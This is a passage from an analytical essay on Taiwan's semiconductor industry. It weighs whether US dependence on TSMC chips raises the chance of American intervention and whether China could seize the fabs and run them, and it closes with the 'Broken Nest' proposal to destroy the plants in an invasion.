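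Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, uses this history in the Taipei Times to argue that the silicon shield is a myth. He thinks Washington would value the island's position even if its economy were as small as Guam's. Oeuillet overstates how consistent American policy has been since 1945, given what Truman said in January 1950. But he is right that the United States has protected Taiwan without needing its chips, as it did again when it sent carriers in 1996.

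The non-economic reasons for defending Taiwan still apply. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based magazine, that Washington cares about remaining a global leader. If China took the island, its forces would be closer to Japan, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and other allies might trust American support less.

These cases show that chips are not necessary for American intervention, but they could still make it more likely. Intervention was also much less dangerous then. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and in 1996 its forces could do little against an aircraft carrier. In most runs of a war game that CSIS published in 2023, the United States lost two carriers. Suppose Washington's older reasons for fighting are worth 80 to it. If it expected losses of 40 from a war, another 20 for chips would not change its decision,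 but if it expected losses of 90, the 20 would. Chips may therefore matter more now than they would have in the 1950s, even though the older reasons are still the larger ones.

Some Taiwanese see evidence of this in arms sales. Domino Theory counted at least 41 notifications to Congress of new sales between 2017 and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous decade. TSMC and the American government began discussing a fab in Arizona in 2017. The timing fits but is weak evidence, because rivalry between Washington and Beijing intensified in the same years and China put more military pressure on the island. The first Trump administration also moved away from bundling sales into occasional large packages, which increases the number of notifications even if the value stays the same.

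### What a war would do to the supply

A country that needs Taiwan's chips has a reason to want peace there, but once a war has started, fighting may not save the supply. Let V be the value to the United States of continuing to get the chips. Let f be the chance that the supply survives if American forces fight, and s the chance that it survives, with American companies still able to buy, if they stay out. As a reason to fight, the chips are worth V × (f − s). Here are three invented cases in which V is 100:

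| Case | f | s | Value of chips as a reason to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion that stops the fabs whatever Washington does | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Invasion that a quick settlement could end with the fabs intact | 10% | 40% | −30 |
| Blockade that American escorts could break | 60% | 30% | 30 |

If fighting would reduce the chances of keeping the chips, they are a reason for the United States to stay out, and doubling their value would double the pressure to settle. Washington might urge Taipei to accept terms it would otherwise refuse, in the hope that TSMC would keep shipping. Greater dependence therefore makes intervention more likely only if fighting would improve the chances of keeping the chips. That is most plausible in a blockade, when the fabs may be undamaged and the problem is getting ships and aircraft through.

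Bloomberg Economics' estimates also make it hard to justify a full war as a way to protect the economy. If intervention turned a year-long blockade into a war, the American economy would lose about twice as much as if Washington had accepted the blockade. The comparison is rough, because the two scenarios make different assumptions about trade, and a short show of force might end a blockade in weeks.

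A threat to fight could still be worth making, because if it worked there would be no war and the chips would keep coming. But if China attacked anyway, Washington might be better off not carrying out the threat, which economists call a time-inconsistency problem. Chinese leaders can see this too, so they may discount a threat that rests mainly on chips. Governments usually deal with the problem by making it harder for themselves to back down, for example by signing a treaty or stationing troops where an attack would kill them. Dependence on a supplier doesn't have this effect. A commitment based purely on chips would have nothing left to protect if an invader destroyed the fabs on the first day.

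However, if Washington mainly wanted to keep the fabs away from China, it might fight even if it expected to lose its own chip supply. The strength of that motive depends on how much Washington fears that China could get useful production out of captured plants.

### The comparison with Kuwait

Addison expected American intervention because he thought the United States had already fought one war largely over oil, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Oil was certainly one reason. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's proven reserves, and Saudi Arabia, which looked as if it might be next, had another quarter. President George H. W. Bush said publicly that American jobs and the American way of life would suffer if Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, controlled so much of the world's oil. Bush also cited the principle that one country should not take over another, and it is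 hard to say what he would have done if Kuwait had had no oil.

The case is good evidence that Washington will sometimes fight when a vital commodity is at stake. But deterrence failed, because Iraq invaded anyway. About a week before the invasion, the American ambassador had told Saddam that Washington took no position on Arab border disputes such as Iraq's with Kuwait. Historians disagree about how much this influenced him, but he doesn't seem to have expected half a million American troops. American dependence on Gulf oil raised the chance of intervention without raising Saddam's estimate of it enough to deter him, so the argument failed at the third step.

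In 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from taking control of the Persian Gulf. He was thinking of the Soviet Union rather than Iraq, which was already in the region, but the declaration was still a public commitment to protect oil supplies. No president has made an equivalent declaration about Taiwan's chips.

The military situations are also very different. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not stop the United States from spending months building up its forces in Saudi Arabia. The United Nations Security Council authorised the war. Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would be fighting a nuclear-armed China close to the Chinese coast, and China could veto any Security Council resolution.

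Chips are a stronger motive than oil in one respect, because they are harder to replace. Saudi Arabia and other producers made up for most of the missing Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil within months, whereas nobody has enough spare fabs to replace TSMC. But oil fields are much easier to restore than fabs. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells, and firefighters put out the last of them in November 1991. The oil was still in the ground, and output returned to about its old level within roughly two years. A damaged fab would take much longer to replace, and it would need staff, foreign equipment and a steady power supply. Kuwait could therefore be worth fighting for even after its wells had burned, but it is less clear that Taiwan would be worth fighting for to get chips once its fabs were damaged.

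### What American officials and voters have said

American officials more readily cite chips as a reason to care about Taiwan than as a reason to fight for it. The Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy, published in late 2025, that the attention to Taiwan was due partly to semiconductors but mostly to the island's position, which controls access to the Pacific and separates Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia. The administration also called deterring a conflict there a priority, but did not say how it would act if China attacked.

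After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force "a terrible mistake", according to Tom's Hardware. His statement doesn't commit the United States to anything. Before the trip, a bipartisan group of senators had written to Trump that American support for the island was not up for negotiation. Some of the president's close advisers think that China could invade within five years and threaten the supply of chips for the American AI boom, according to an Axios report relayed by Semafor. That concern could still lead the United States to move the supply elsewhere rather than defend it.

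Vivek Ramaswamy was unusually explicit in tying Taiwan's defense to chips when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023. He said he would defend Taiwan until the United States had semiconductor independence, which he expected by 2028, and that the commitment would change after that. Ramaswamy was not in office and didn't win, but his position shows the weakness of a commitment based only on chips, since Beijing could wait for it to expire.

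Public opinion gives only indirect evidence of whether the United States would fight to protect its chip supply. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 62 percent of Americans favoured using the navy to prevent a Chinese blockade if China invaded Taiwan, while 40 percent favoured sending troops. Voters may think a naval operation is less dangerous, so the gap is not evidence that chips matter to them. To measure the effect of chips, a pollster could tell one randomly chosen group that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, tell another that it is a democracy, and give a third no reason at all. The difference in support between the first and third groups would estimate how much the chip argument matters. That estimate might not hold in a war, when people would face casualties or a nuclear threat and a president who wanted to fight would give them several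 reasons at once.

Taiwanese opinion is divided too. In polls over the past five years, about half of the public expected the United States to send soldiers if China invaded, according to research by a government-funded institute in Taipei cited in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). That share has barely changed during the AI boom, although American dependence on the island's chips has grown enormously. Taiwanese people therefore don't seem to see the boom as a new guarantee of American protection, though the shield's deterrent effect depends on Beijing's expectations rather than theirs.

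### Whether AI has raised the stakes for Washington

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that AI has made the island more important to the United States but has changed much less for China. She notes that Chinese leaders wanted unification long before large language models existed, and that Xi has tied it to his personal legacy. Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Hsiao thinks this would make little sense if Xi mainly wanted Taiwan for its fabs. However, a government could stop buying from an unreliable supplier and still hope to control it one day.

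Hsiao gives more concrete evidence of American dependence on Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform depends on 150 supply chain partners there. AMD's Helios system uses Taiwanese companies for packaging and server assembly, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to manufacture Jalapeño, the first AI chip it designed in-house. Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that new plants will make enough difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because companies in Arizona face shortages of labour and water. American developers are only months ahead, so even a fairly short interruption could erase much of their lead.

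This is good evidence of dependence, and it makes a stronger motive plausible. The effect on deterrence is less certain, because the change Hsiao describes would affect both halves of the silicon shield. If American dependence raised Beijing's estimate of the chance of intervention from 50 to 60 percent, its expected loss from an attack would rise by 20 units. But if Chinese companies also stopped using TSMC, and Beijing's loss from disrupted supplies fell from 50 to 40, the net increase would be 10. If the estimate rose by only two percentage points, adding 4 units, deterrence would be weaker than before. Greater American dependence could also give China a motive to cut off the chips.

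Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to argue for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both to Americans and to Beijing. Feith, writing with Alexander Benard of the Hudson Institute, makes a more forceful version of the argument in The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026). They object to treating the island as one more item to negotiate with China. They think a country trying to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry the race depends on. Their concern about who controls the fabs would still apply if a war interrupted American supplies, but it would matter much less if the fabs did not survive or could not run without foreign help.

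#### Taipei's campaign and Goldstein's reply

Taiwan's government has been trying to strengthen America's motive to defend the island. In March 2026 Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim told American technology executives and politicians that the two countries were "indispensable, complementary partners" in AI (Fang, 2026). In June Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung published an essay on a news site in St Kitts and Nevis, one of the few countries that recognise Taipei. In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, Lin (2026) called the island the fulcrum of the global balance of power and said it made roughly 90 percent of the world's AI servers.

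Lin made the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in November. He borrowed a comparison from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who described AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin wrote that the United States needs an advantage in every layer and cannot get it without Taiwan. He also rejected Trump's complaint that the island stole America's chip industry, and said that Taiwanese manufacturing had lowered American costs. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department replied by praising Taiwan as a democracy and the fourth-largest American trading partner, and by welcoming TSMC's additional $100 billion of investment in the United States. The reply was friendly and focused on trade, and Lin had not openly asked for a promise to fight.

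Taipei has had some success in joining American plans for the chip industry. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, an initiative for secure chip supply chains. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) predicted that it would deepen the two sides' mutual dependence, which gives the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security. Japan, the European Union and 23 others have signed the declaration, but the State Department lists Taiwan only as a "non-signatory participant", probably because Washington does not recognise it as a state. The arrangement may protect supply chains in peacetime, but it does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan.

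Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, does not think that guarding factories in Taiwan can justify a war. China has nuclear weapons, cares a great deal about the island and would be fighting close to home, while he regards the interests at stake as secondary for most Americans. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomed TSMC's plants in Arizona but feared that they would give Americans an economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He wrote that the investment might come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American military help.

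Goldstein is arguing about what the United States should do, but his worry makes sense only if the chips might draw it into a war. In that sense he agrees with Lin about the mechanism. His argument is persuasive against a war fought to keep buying processors. Even a 2 percent chance that such a war would turn nuclear could easily make the expected loss greater than the harm from several years of slower AI development. His argument is less decisive against Benard and Feith, who think that leadership in AI affects which country will be dominant for a long time. It also doesn't settle whether Washington should defend Taiwan for other reasons, such as its treaty with Japan.

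Relying on its chips for protection also has drawbacks for Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) suggested that belief in the silicon shield had probably contributed to Taipei's low defence spending. If so, the belief made conquest easier, which raises B. Feith, who disagrees with Defense Priorities about the importance of the chips, told the Taipei forum that people in Washington were worried about Taiwan spending too little on defence. Under pressure from Trump, Taipei has committed to spending 5 percent of GDP on defence, according to ABC News. Oeuillet fears that talk of indispensable chips makes Taiwanese people seem to be holding the world hostage, and thinks they would do better to persuade voters in other democracies to care about them.

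### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which gave Beijing several chances to judge whether the United States would fight. At the Beijing summit in May, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese account reported by PBS. Trump then told an interviewer that American policy had not changed. He also said "we're supposed to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war" and that he was not looking for that, according to Fox News' *Trump reaffirms US policy on Taiwan after Xi's warning* (2026).

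In the interview, Trump said he wanted all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to the United States because the situation around the island was so tense, according to Central News Agency's *Trump Discusses Taiwan Issue in Fox News Interview After Meeting with Xi* (2026). He didn't offer the chips as a reason to defend Taiwan. He also thought that China would probably not act while he was president but might do so afterwards. Beijing could take that as confidence in his own deterrent effect, or as a hint that the commitment to Taiwan was personal and would end with his term.

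Trump was equally noncommittal about a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he had not approved. He called such sales a "very good negotiating chip" with China, a remark that alarmed many people on the island, according to Mistreanu (2026). In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. If Trump is willing to trade weapons for Chinese concessions, Beijing has some reason to think he would also bargain in a crisis. That would fit the scenario in which dependence on chips favours a settlement.

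Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September. The two governments launched a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted that the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, while the Chinese foreign ministry included it in its account. The omission might mean Trump had conceded nothing, or only that he preferred to advertise the trade deals.

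At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that it did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and had an interest in reporting that remark. American governments have used similar wording since the 1990s, so it was not a new concession, and Beijing would prefer them to say that they oppose independence. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but in Xinhua's account this was separate from the discussion of Taiwan, and neither leader linked the island's security to its chips.

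Trump's public remarks therefore give Beijing little reason to see American intervention as more likely because of chips, and some reason to see it as less likely. But such remarks are an unreliable guide to what he or a successor would do after an attack, as Truman's reversal in 1950 showed. American policy may also change before then. Brookings (2026) commissioned five papers on the subject with the research organisation RAND, and no author wanted to keep the current approach unchanged.

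Beijing can also watch what American forces and officials do. An $11 billion arms package approved in late 2025 is going ahead, and Taiwan received its first two long-delayed F-16V fighters in October 2026, with three more in November. In the summer the unofficial American embassy in Taipei published a photograph of the American and Taiwanese coast guards patrolling together, although Washington rarely acknowledges direct defence cooperation. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence researcher in Taipei, told ABC News that the patrol reflected decades of joint work and training, much of which predated the AI boom.

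## Whether China could seize the chip plants and run them

If an occupying force could keep TSMC's fabs running, Taiwan's chips would give Beijing an extra reason to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* describes the fear that China would annex the island, stop exporting chips to the United States and use the best ones to modernise its forces faster. In June 2022 a senior Chinese government economist said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*.

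How much this should worry Taiwan depends on the chance that captured fabs would work. If working fabs were worth 100 units to Beijing, a 5 percent chance of getting them would add only 5 to B, the gain its leaders expect from attacking, while a 50 percent chance would add 50. The 50 percent chance would also roughly halve L, their expected loss from disrupted chip supplies, because China would keep its supply if the fabs kept running. Leaders who started with a B of 30 and an L of 50 would hold back, but they would attack if a 50 percent chance of working fabs raised B to 80 and cut L to 25.

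Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, put the chance that China could seize the company's plants and run them at about zero. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022). He said an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable", because it depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software that diagnoses faults. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, and he didn't say how long a fab would take to stop. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, also thinks it would be extremely hard to keep the plants going without imported supplies and maintenance, according to *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023).

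### What a fab needs to keep running

| Requirement | Who would control it after a conquest | How soon production would suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged clean rooms | China, if the fighting spared them | At once |
| Electricity and water | China | Within minutes |
| Engineers | The engineers themselves | Probably within days |
| Chemicals and gases | Mainly Japanese, American and European firms | Weeks to a few months |
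| Servicing, software and spare parts | ASML and other foreign toolmakers | Soon for EUV machines, perhaps a year for others |
| Chip designs | Mostly American companies | Only when existing designs became outdated |

A fab needs all six of these at the same time. If an occupier had an 80 percent chance of securing each one, and the chances were independent, the fab would have a 26 percent chance of running. In practice, the occupier would tend to secure most of them or lose most of them, because a long war could wreck power stations, drive engineers abroad and bring sanctions, whereas a quick surrender might leave nearly everything in place.

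Clean rooms filter out dust that would ruin a chip, so even modest damage can stop production. In March 2021 a fire burned about 600 square metres of a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan. Even with Japanese and foreign suppliers rushing to replace its machines, the company needed four weeks to restart production and more than three months to restore full capacity. An occupier under sanctions could not count on that help. But the buildings cope well with some shocks, and TSMC had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within ten hours of a strong earthquake in April 2024.

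Power cuts do damage almost immediately because they stop machines in the middle of delicate steps. After a 13-minute power cut at a memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, in June 2019, Western Digital, one of the plant's two operators, expected recovery to take about a month. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, has warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning and defended the industry's resilience, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Energy would be less of a problem for a successful occupier, since China could ship in fuel once it controlled the ports, though repairing the grid might still take months. Water supply is mostly a local matter, and TSMC got through a severe drought in 2021 partly by hiring tanker trucks.

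Chemicals would last longer, but a fab can't use whatever is available. In January 2019 a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers, cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Later that year Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, where manufacturers reportedly had between a few weeks' and three months' supply. The manufacturers found other suppliers and Japan approved some shipments, so production never stopped. An occupied TSMC would have fewer alternatives if Japan, Europe and the United States all refused to sell.

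China controls a few of the inputs itself. TSMC is looking for replacements for rare-earth components in its factory equipment because Chinese export controls could interrupt the supply, according to Modern Diplomacy's *TSMC Seeks Alternatives to China-Controlled Rare Earths to Safeguard Chip Production* (2026). A Chinese occupier would not have that problem, and Beijing could threaten to withhold the same materials from foreign toolmakers that refused to service the plants.

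Servicing is probably the hardest requirement to meet. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep staff at fabs full-time to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts it cites think all advanced lithography and etching tools in China would stop working within a year without this support. EUV machines would probably stop sooner because they need more upkeep. For example, tin from the light source gradually dirties the nearest mirror, so technicians have to keep replacing the mirror. ASML earned €2.76 billion from maintenance and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 percent of its revenue, according to TrendForce figures.

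A fab would usually become uneconomic before its machines stopped working. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment lower the yield. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.99 percent of the chips unharmed, about 90 percent survive to the end. If poor maintenance reduces the figure for each step to 99.9 percent, only 37 percent survive.

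Obtaining chip designs would be a less immediate problem. A fab prints each chip with a set of patterned plates called masks, so an occupier who captured Nvidia's masks could keep making Nvidia's existing processors. Those processors would still need high-bandwidth memory from South Korean or American companies, or a Chinese substitute. Nvidia and Apple would stop supplying new designs, but Chinese companies have their own. TSMC made Huawei's 5 nm phone processors until American export controls ended the business in September 2020.

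TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. An occupier could order engineers to work, but they could easily do the job badly, and a foreign manager might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. On the other hand, experienced engineers who cooperate can be very valuable to China. Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC, became joint chief executive of the Chinese foundry SMIC and gets much of the credit for its progress.

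### The reported remote shutdown

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The story relied on anonymous sources. Two said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

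Two days later a Taiwanese lawmaker asked Wu Cheng-wen, the new science and technology minister, about the story. Wu said modern manufacturing technology makes it possible to stop any machine linked to the internet, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He was speaking about connected machines in general, and his answer doesn't show that he knew of a particular arrangement with ASML. The capability is plausible, but no company or government has publicly confirmed it in any detail.

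It's also unclear whether a remote shutdown would work in a war. If ASML has to send a command, an attacker might cut Taiwan's undersea cables before it arrives. If the machines instead need regular permission to keep running, cutting the cables would stop them. Skilled engineers might also be able to break a software lock eventually.

A shutdown would probably matter most in the first few weeks, before a lack of parts stopped the machines anyway. TechCentral's sources say EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spares. But TechCentral also reports that customers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance themselves under their contracts. A captured fab with willing staff and a good stock of parts could therefore keep running longer than one with neither. The reported shutdown covers only EUV machines, so it would not affect older production lines.

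### Denying China the industry by withholding supplies

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Washington could make captured fabs useless just by stopping American companies from supporting them. Three of these companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers or detect tiny defects. Without their help, China could not maintain the equipment it had taken, let alone keep up with competitors. The article also argues that Beijing is unlikely to start a war to gain TSMC, or to refrain from one for fear of losing the fabs.

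As Pham and Scholten argue, seizing TSMC would be unrewarding because its fabs need foreign inputs. Taiwan would therefore be more worth seizing if it learned to produce everything the fabs need, or if Chinese companies learned to supply them.

China's experience suggests that a fab can keep running for some time after losing American support. In October 2022 Washington barred American companies and citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, and toolmakers pulled staff out of the memory manufacturer YMTC, but it kept producing. The next year Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. However, these fabs could still get servicing from ASML and many parts from other countries, and they had no EUV machines to maintain. An occupied TSMC might lose all its foreign support at once, and its newest processes need EUV.

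The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would provide a better test. It would ban selling leading Chinese chipmakers immersion lithography machines, the best kind they can still buy. It would also stop allied companies from servicing the machines those chipmakers already have, which would reduce the fabs' capacity over time, according to The Next Web. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that production at China's two main memory manufacturers would fall if ASML suddenly stopped sales or servicing.

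A pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography argues in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) that such a ban would backfire. By the engineer's estimate, China has about 350 advanced machines of this type. Once ASML withdrew, a Chinese toolmaker could take over their maintenance, dismantle them and collect performance data that even the fabs using them cannot see. China could then learn to build its own. If this is right, withholding support from captured fabs would also speed up China's efforts to do without it, though perhaps not enough to save the EUV lines.

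Washington would also need its allies' cooperation. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. But Dutch opposition to a peacetime ban is poor evidence of what the Dutch government would do after an invasion, when public anger would be much greater. The United States also has some leverage, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for EUV machines.

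### What China could still gain

Even if the leading-edge lines stopped, China could still benefit from Taiwan's older fabs. They use lithography machines that Chinese engineers already know how to run, and Chinese companies can supply more of the other equipment. TSMC's original 7 nm process did not need EUV. Nvidia used that process for the A100, which was the leading AI processor in 2020 but is now several generations old. China can already make 7 nm chips, so the main benefit would be more of them and probably a better yield.

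The older lines would be more useful as leverage over other countries. Based on 2022 capacity, controlling Taiwan's older fabs as well as its own would give Beijing nearly two-thirds of the world's capacity for logic chips of 28 nm and older, which go into cars, appliances and many weapons. Making these chips doesn't require ASML's most advanced machines.

The newest fabs would also hold valuable unfinished wafers. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly three months to make, so at TSMC's target of 165,000 3 nm wafers a month, about 500,000 would be in progress at any time. Finishing even part of them would give China a large supply of advanced chips. But half-made wafers are worth very little, and some would spoil if they waited too long between steps. To finish them, China would have to keep the fabs running during the weeks when shutdowns, power cuts and missing staff were most likely.

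China could also learn from the machines it seized. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China, which the company denied. Gilli and colleagues think that engineers with access to a machine can learn a good deal about its components and some of its overall design. Access can't give them ASML's relationships with suppliers, or the experience needed to make thousands of processes work together reliably.

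Seizing Taiwan's plants would give China much more to study than one smuggled machine. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker, and China would get a fleet of them, along with production records and perhaps the people who run them. The limits that Gilli and colleagues describe would still apply to building new machines, but what China learned from the plants might shorten that work by years. Those lessons would come too late to keep the fabs running.

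#### Taking TSMC without wrecking it

In *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), Gabriel Collins of Rice University and Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College imagine a much better outcome for Beijing, in which China imposes a quarantine on the island and then offers to lift it in exchange for control of TSMC. Taiwan might remain nominally independent. The fabs and their staff would be unharmed, much like the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia, which Nazi Germany took over shortly before the Second World War.

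They also compare TSMC's staff to the more than 1,600 German rocket specialists and other personnel whom the United States brought over after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that the Germans' knowledge advanced its rocket programmes by ten years. Like TSMC's staff after a Chinese takeover, the Germans were joining a country with plenty of money and engineers. But most of them had good reasons to leave a ruined and occupied Germany, whereas Taiwanese engineers would be working for the government that had taken over their home.

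In this scenario, Collins and Erickson doubt that American allies, or powerful interests in the United States, would agree to cut TSMC off, because doing so would destroy their own supply of chips. Beijing could sell only to countries that accepted its control of Taiwan. It could also reserve the best processors for Chinese companies, or demand foreign designs in return for access. Collins and Erickson think this would give China lasting leverage over every country that depends on advanced chips.

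Foreign suppliers would have leverage too, as Collins and Erickson accept when they describe a standoff based on "mutually assured economic destruction". Time would favour Beijing in one respect, because captured fabs might fail within a year without servicing, while Collins and Erickson think replacing them elsewhere would take at least two or three years and more realistically five. Buyers could therefore face four years of severe shortage after denying China the use of the plants.

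A destructive invasion would probably stop the fabs, so foreign governments would lose few chips by withholding support. The Council on Foreign Relations argument is most convincing in that case. After a quiet takeover, withholding support would mean losing chips from working fabs, which makes Collins and Erickson's doubts more convincing. The fabs are therefore a better reason for Beijing to try coercion than to invade. But it's hard to see why Taipei would give up TSMC under pressure and expect Beijing to ask for nothing more.

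Collins and Erickson also suggest that China could gain an advantage over its competitors even if the fabs failed. The rest of the world would have to use older chips, a market China is on course to dominate, and Beijing might think it could endure the shortage better than its competitors. But Bloomberg Economics estimates that in a war China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States. Chinese leaders could still accept a larger loss if they thought their position would be stronger afterwards.

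### Chinese plans for governing Taiwan

No detailed Chinese plan for running TSMC after a takeover appears to be public. In its 2022 white paper on Taiwan, Beijing promised to protect private property and said unification would make the island's supply chains steadier, but did not explain who would own or manage the chip industry.

Chinese scholars have written more about political control. Blanchette and McGregor (2026), in *After the Invasion*, describe an August 2024 paper in which a think tank in Xiamen urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan on the mainland immediately and prepare for a comprehensive takeover. The Xiamen scholars admitted that opposition to unification had deepened and that many Chinese officials knew little about the island. They also thought the way Beijing governs Hong Kong would not suit Taiwan. The paper soon disappeared from the Chinese internet.

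Beijing would have good reason to keep any plan for the fabs secret, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence that it doesn't care about them. However, the measures Chinese scholars have discussed would make the fabs harder to run. Blanchette and McGregor expect occupation authorities to make officials, lawyers and even business leaders display their loyalty. Those who refused could lose their jobs or go to prison. About a third of Taiwanese voters identify with the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist. If TSMC's employees have similar politics to the rest of the island, more than 20,000 of them support a party that the new authorities would want to eliminate.

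## Proposals to destroy the plants if China invades

Captured chip plants would probably stop working, but Beijing could still hope to keep them running, especially if Taiwan surrendered quickly. Some strategists want to remove that hope by ensuring that the plants would be destroyed before an invader could use them. In the best-known proposal, *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, argued that Taipei should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The article was the year's most downloaded paper in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, according to EurAsian Times' *US Military Journal Suggests Taiwan Should Destroy Its Semiconductor Industry*.

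The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole under a broken nest. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) named two inspirations, the silicon shield and *The Three-Body Problem*. In this series of Chinese science fiction novels, humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal where both civilisations live to a hostile universe that would destroy them both.

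### The case against relying on American forces

McKinney and Harris believed that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. An unnamed Chinese analyst with connections to the navy told them that the PLA aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This is one person's account, and the target is wildly optimistic. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact times, because Beijing might attack whenever it thought the Americans would arrive too late, lose or stay out.

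They also thought the United States would struggle to make its threat believable. A war with China would be ruinous even if the United States won, it might turn nuclear, and victory would leave American forces guarding the island indefinitely. Sending more forces to the region could start an arms race that favours China, which is closer to Taiwan. After American carriers arrived in 1996, for instance, China invested heavily in missiles that could hit them. Harris later added, in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, that Taiwan would be safer with deterrents that didn't depend on who was US president.

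Roger Cliff, who studies China's armed forces at the Army War College, disputed the military premise in *Broken Nest*, a college podcast about the article (Cliff, 2022). He did not think China could conquer Taiwan yet, and he thought the United States could keep it that way by concentrating on a few key capabilities, without an all-out arms race. If he is right, Taiwan doesn't need to replace deterrence by denial with threats of punishment, though it might still want both.

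### A package of punishments and reassurances

McKinney and Harris proposed the threat against TSMC as part of a larger package. Taiwan would buy sea mines, mobile rocket launchers and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles to increase China's losses in an invasion. It would also prepare its people to resist an occupation, at least through civil disobedience and perhaps guerrilla warfare. If the island fell anyway, the United States would lead economic sanctions, and Japan, South Korea and Australia would arm themselves heavily against China. McKinney and Harris also suggested that Washington might let those three countries build nuclear weapons.

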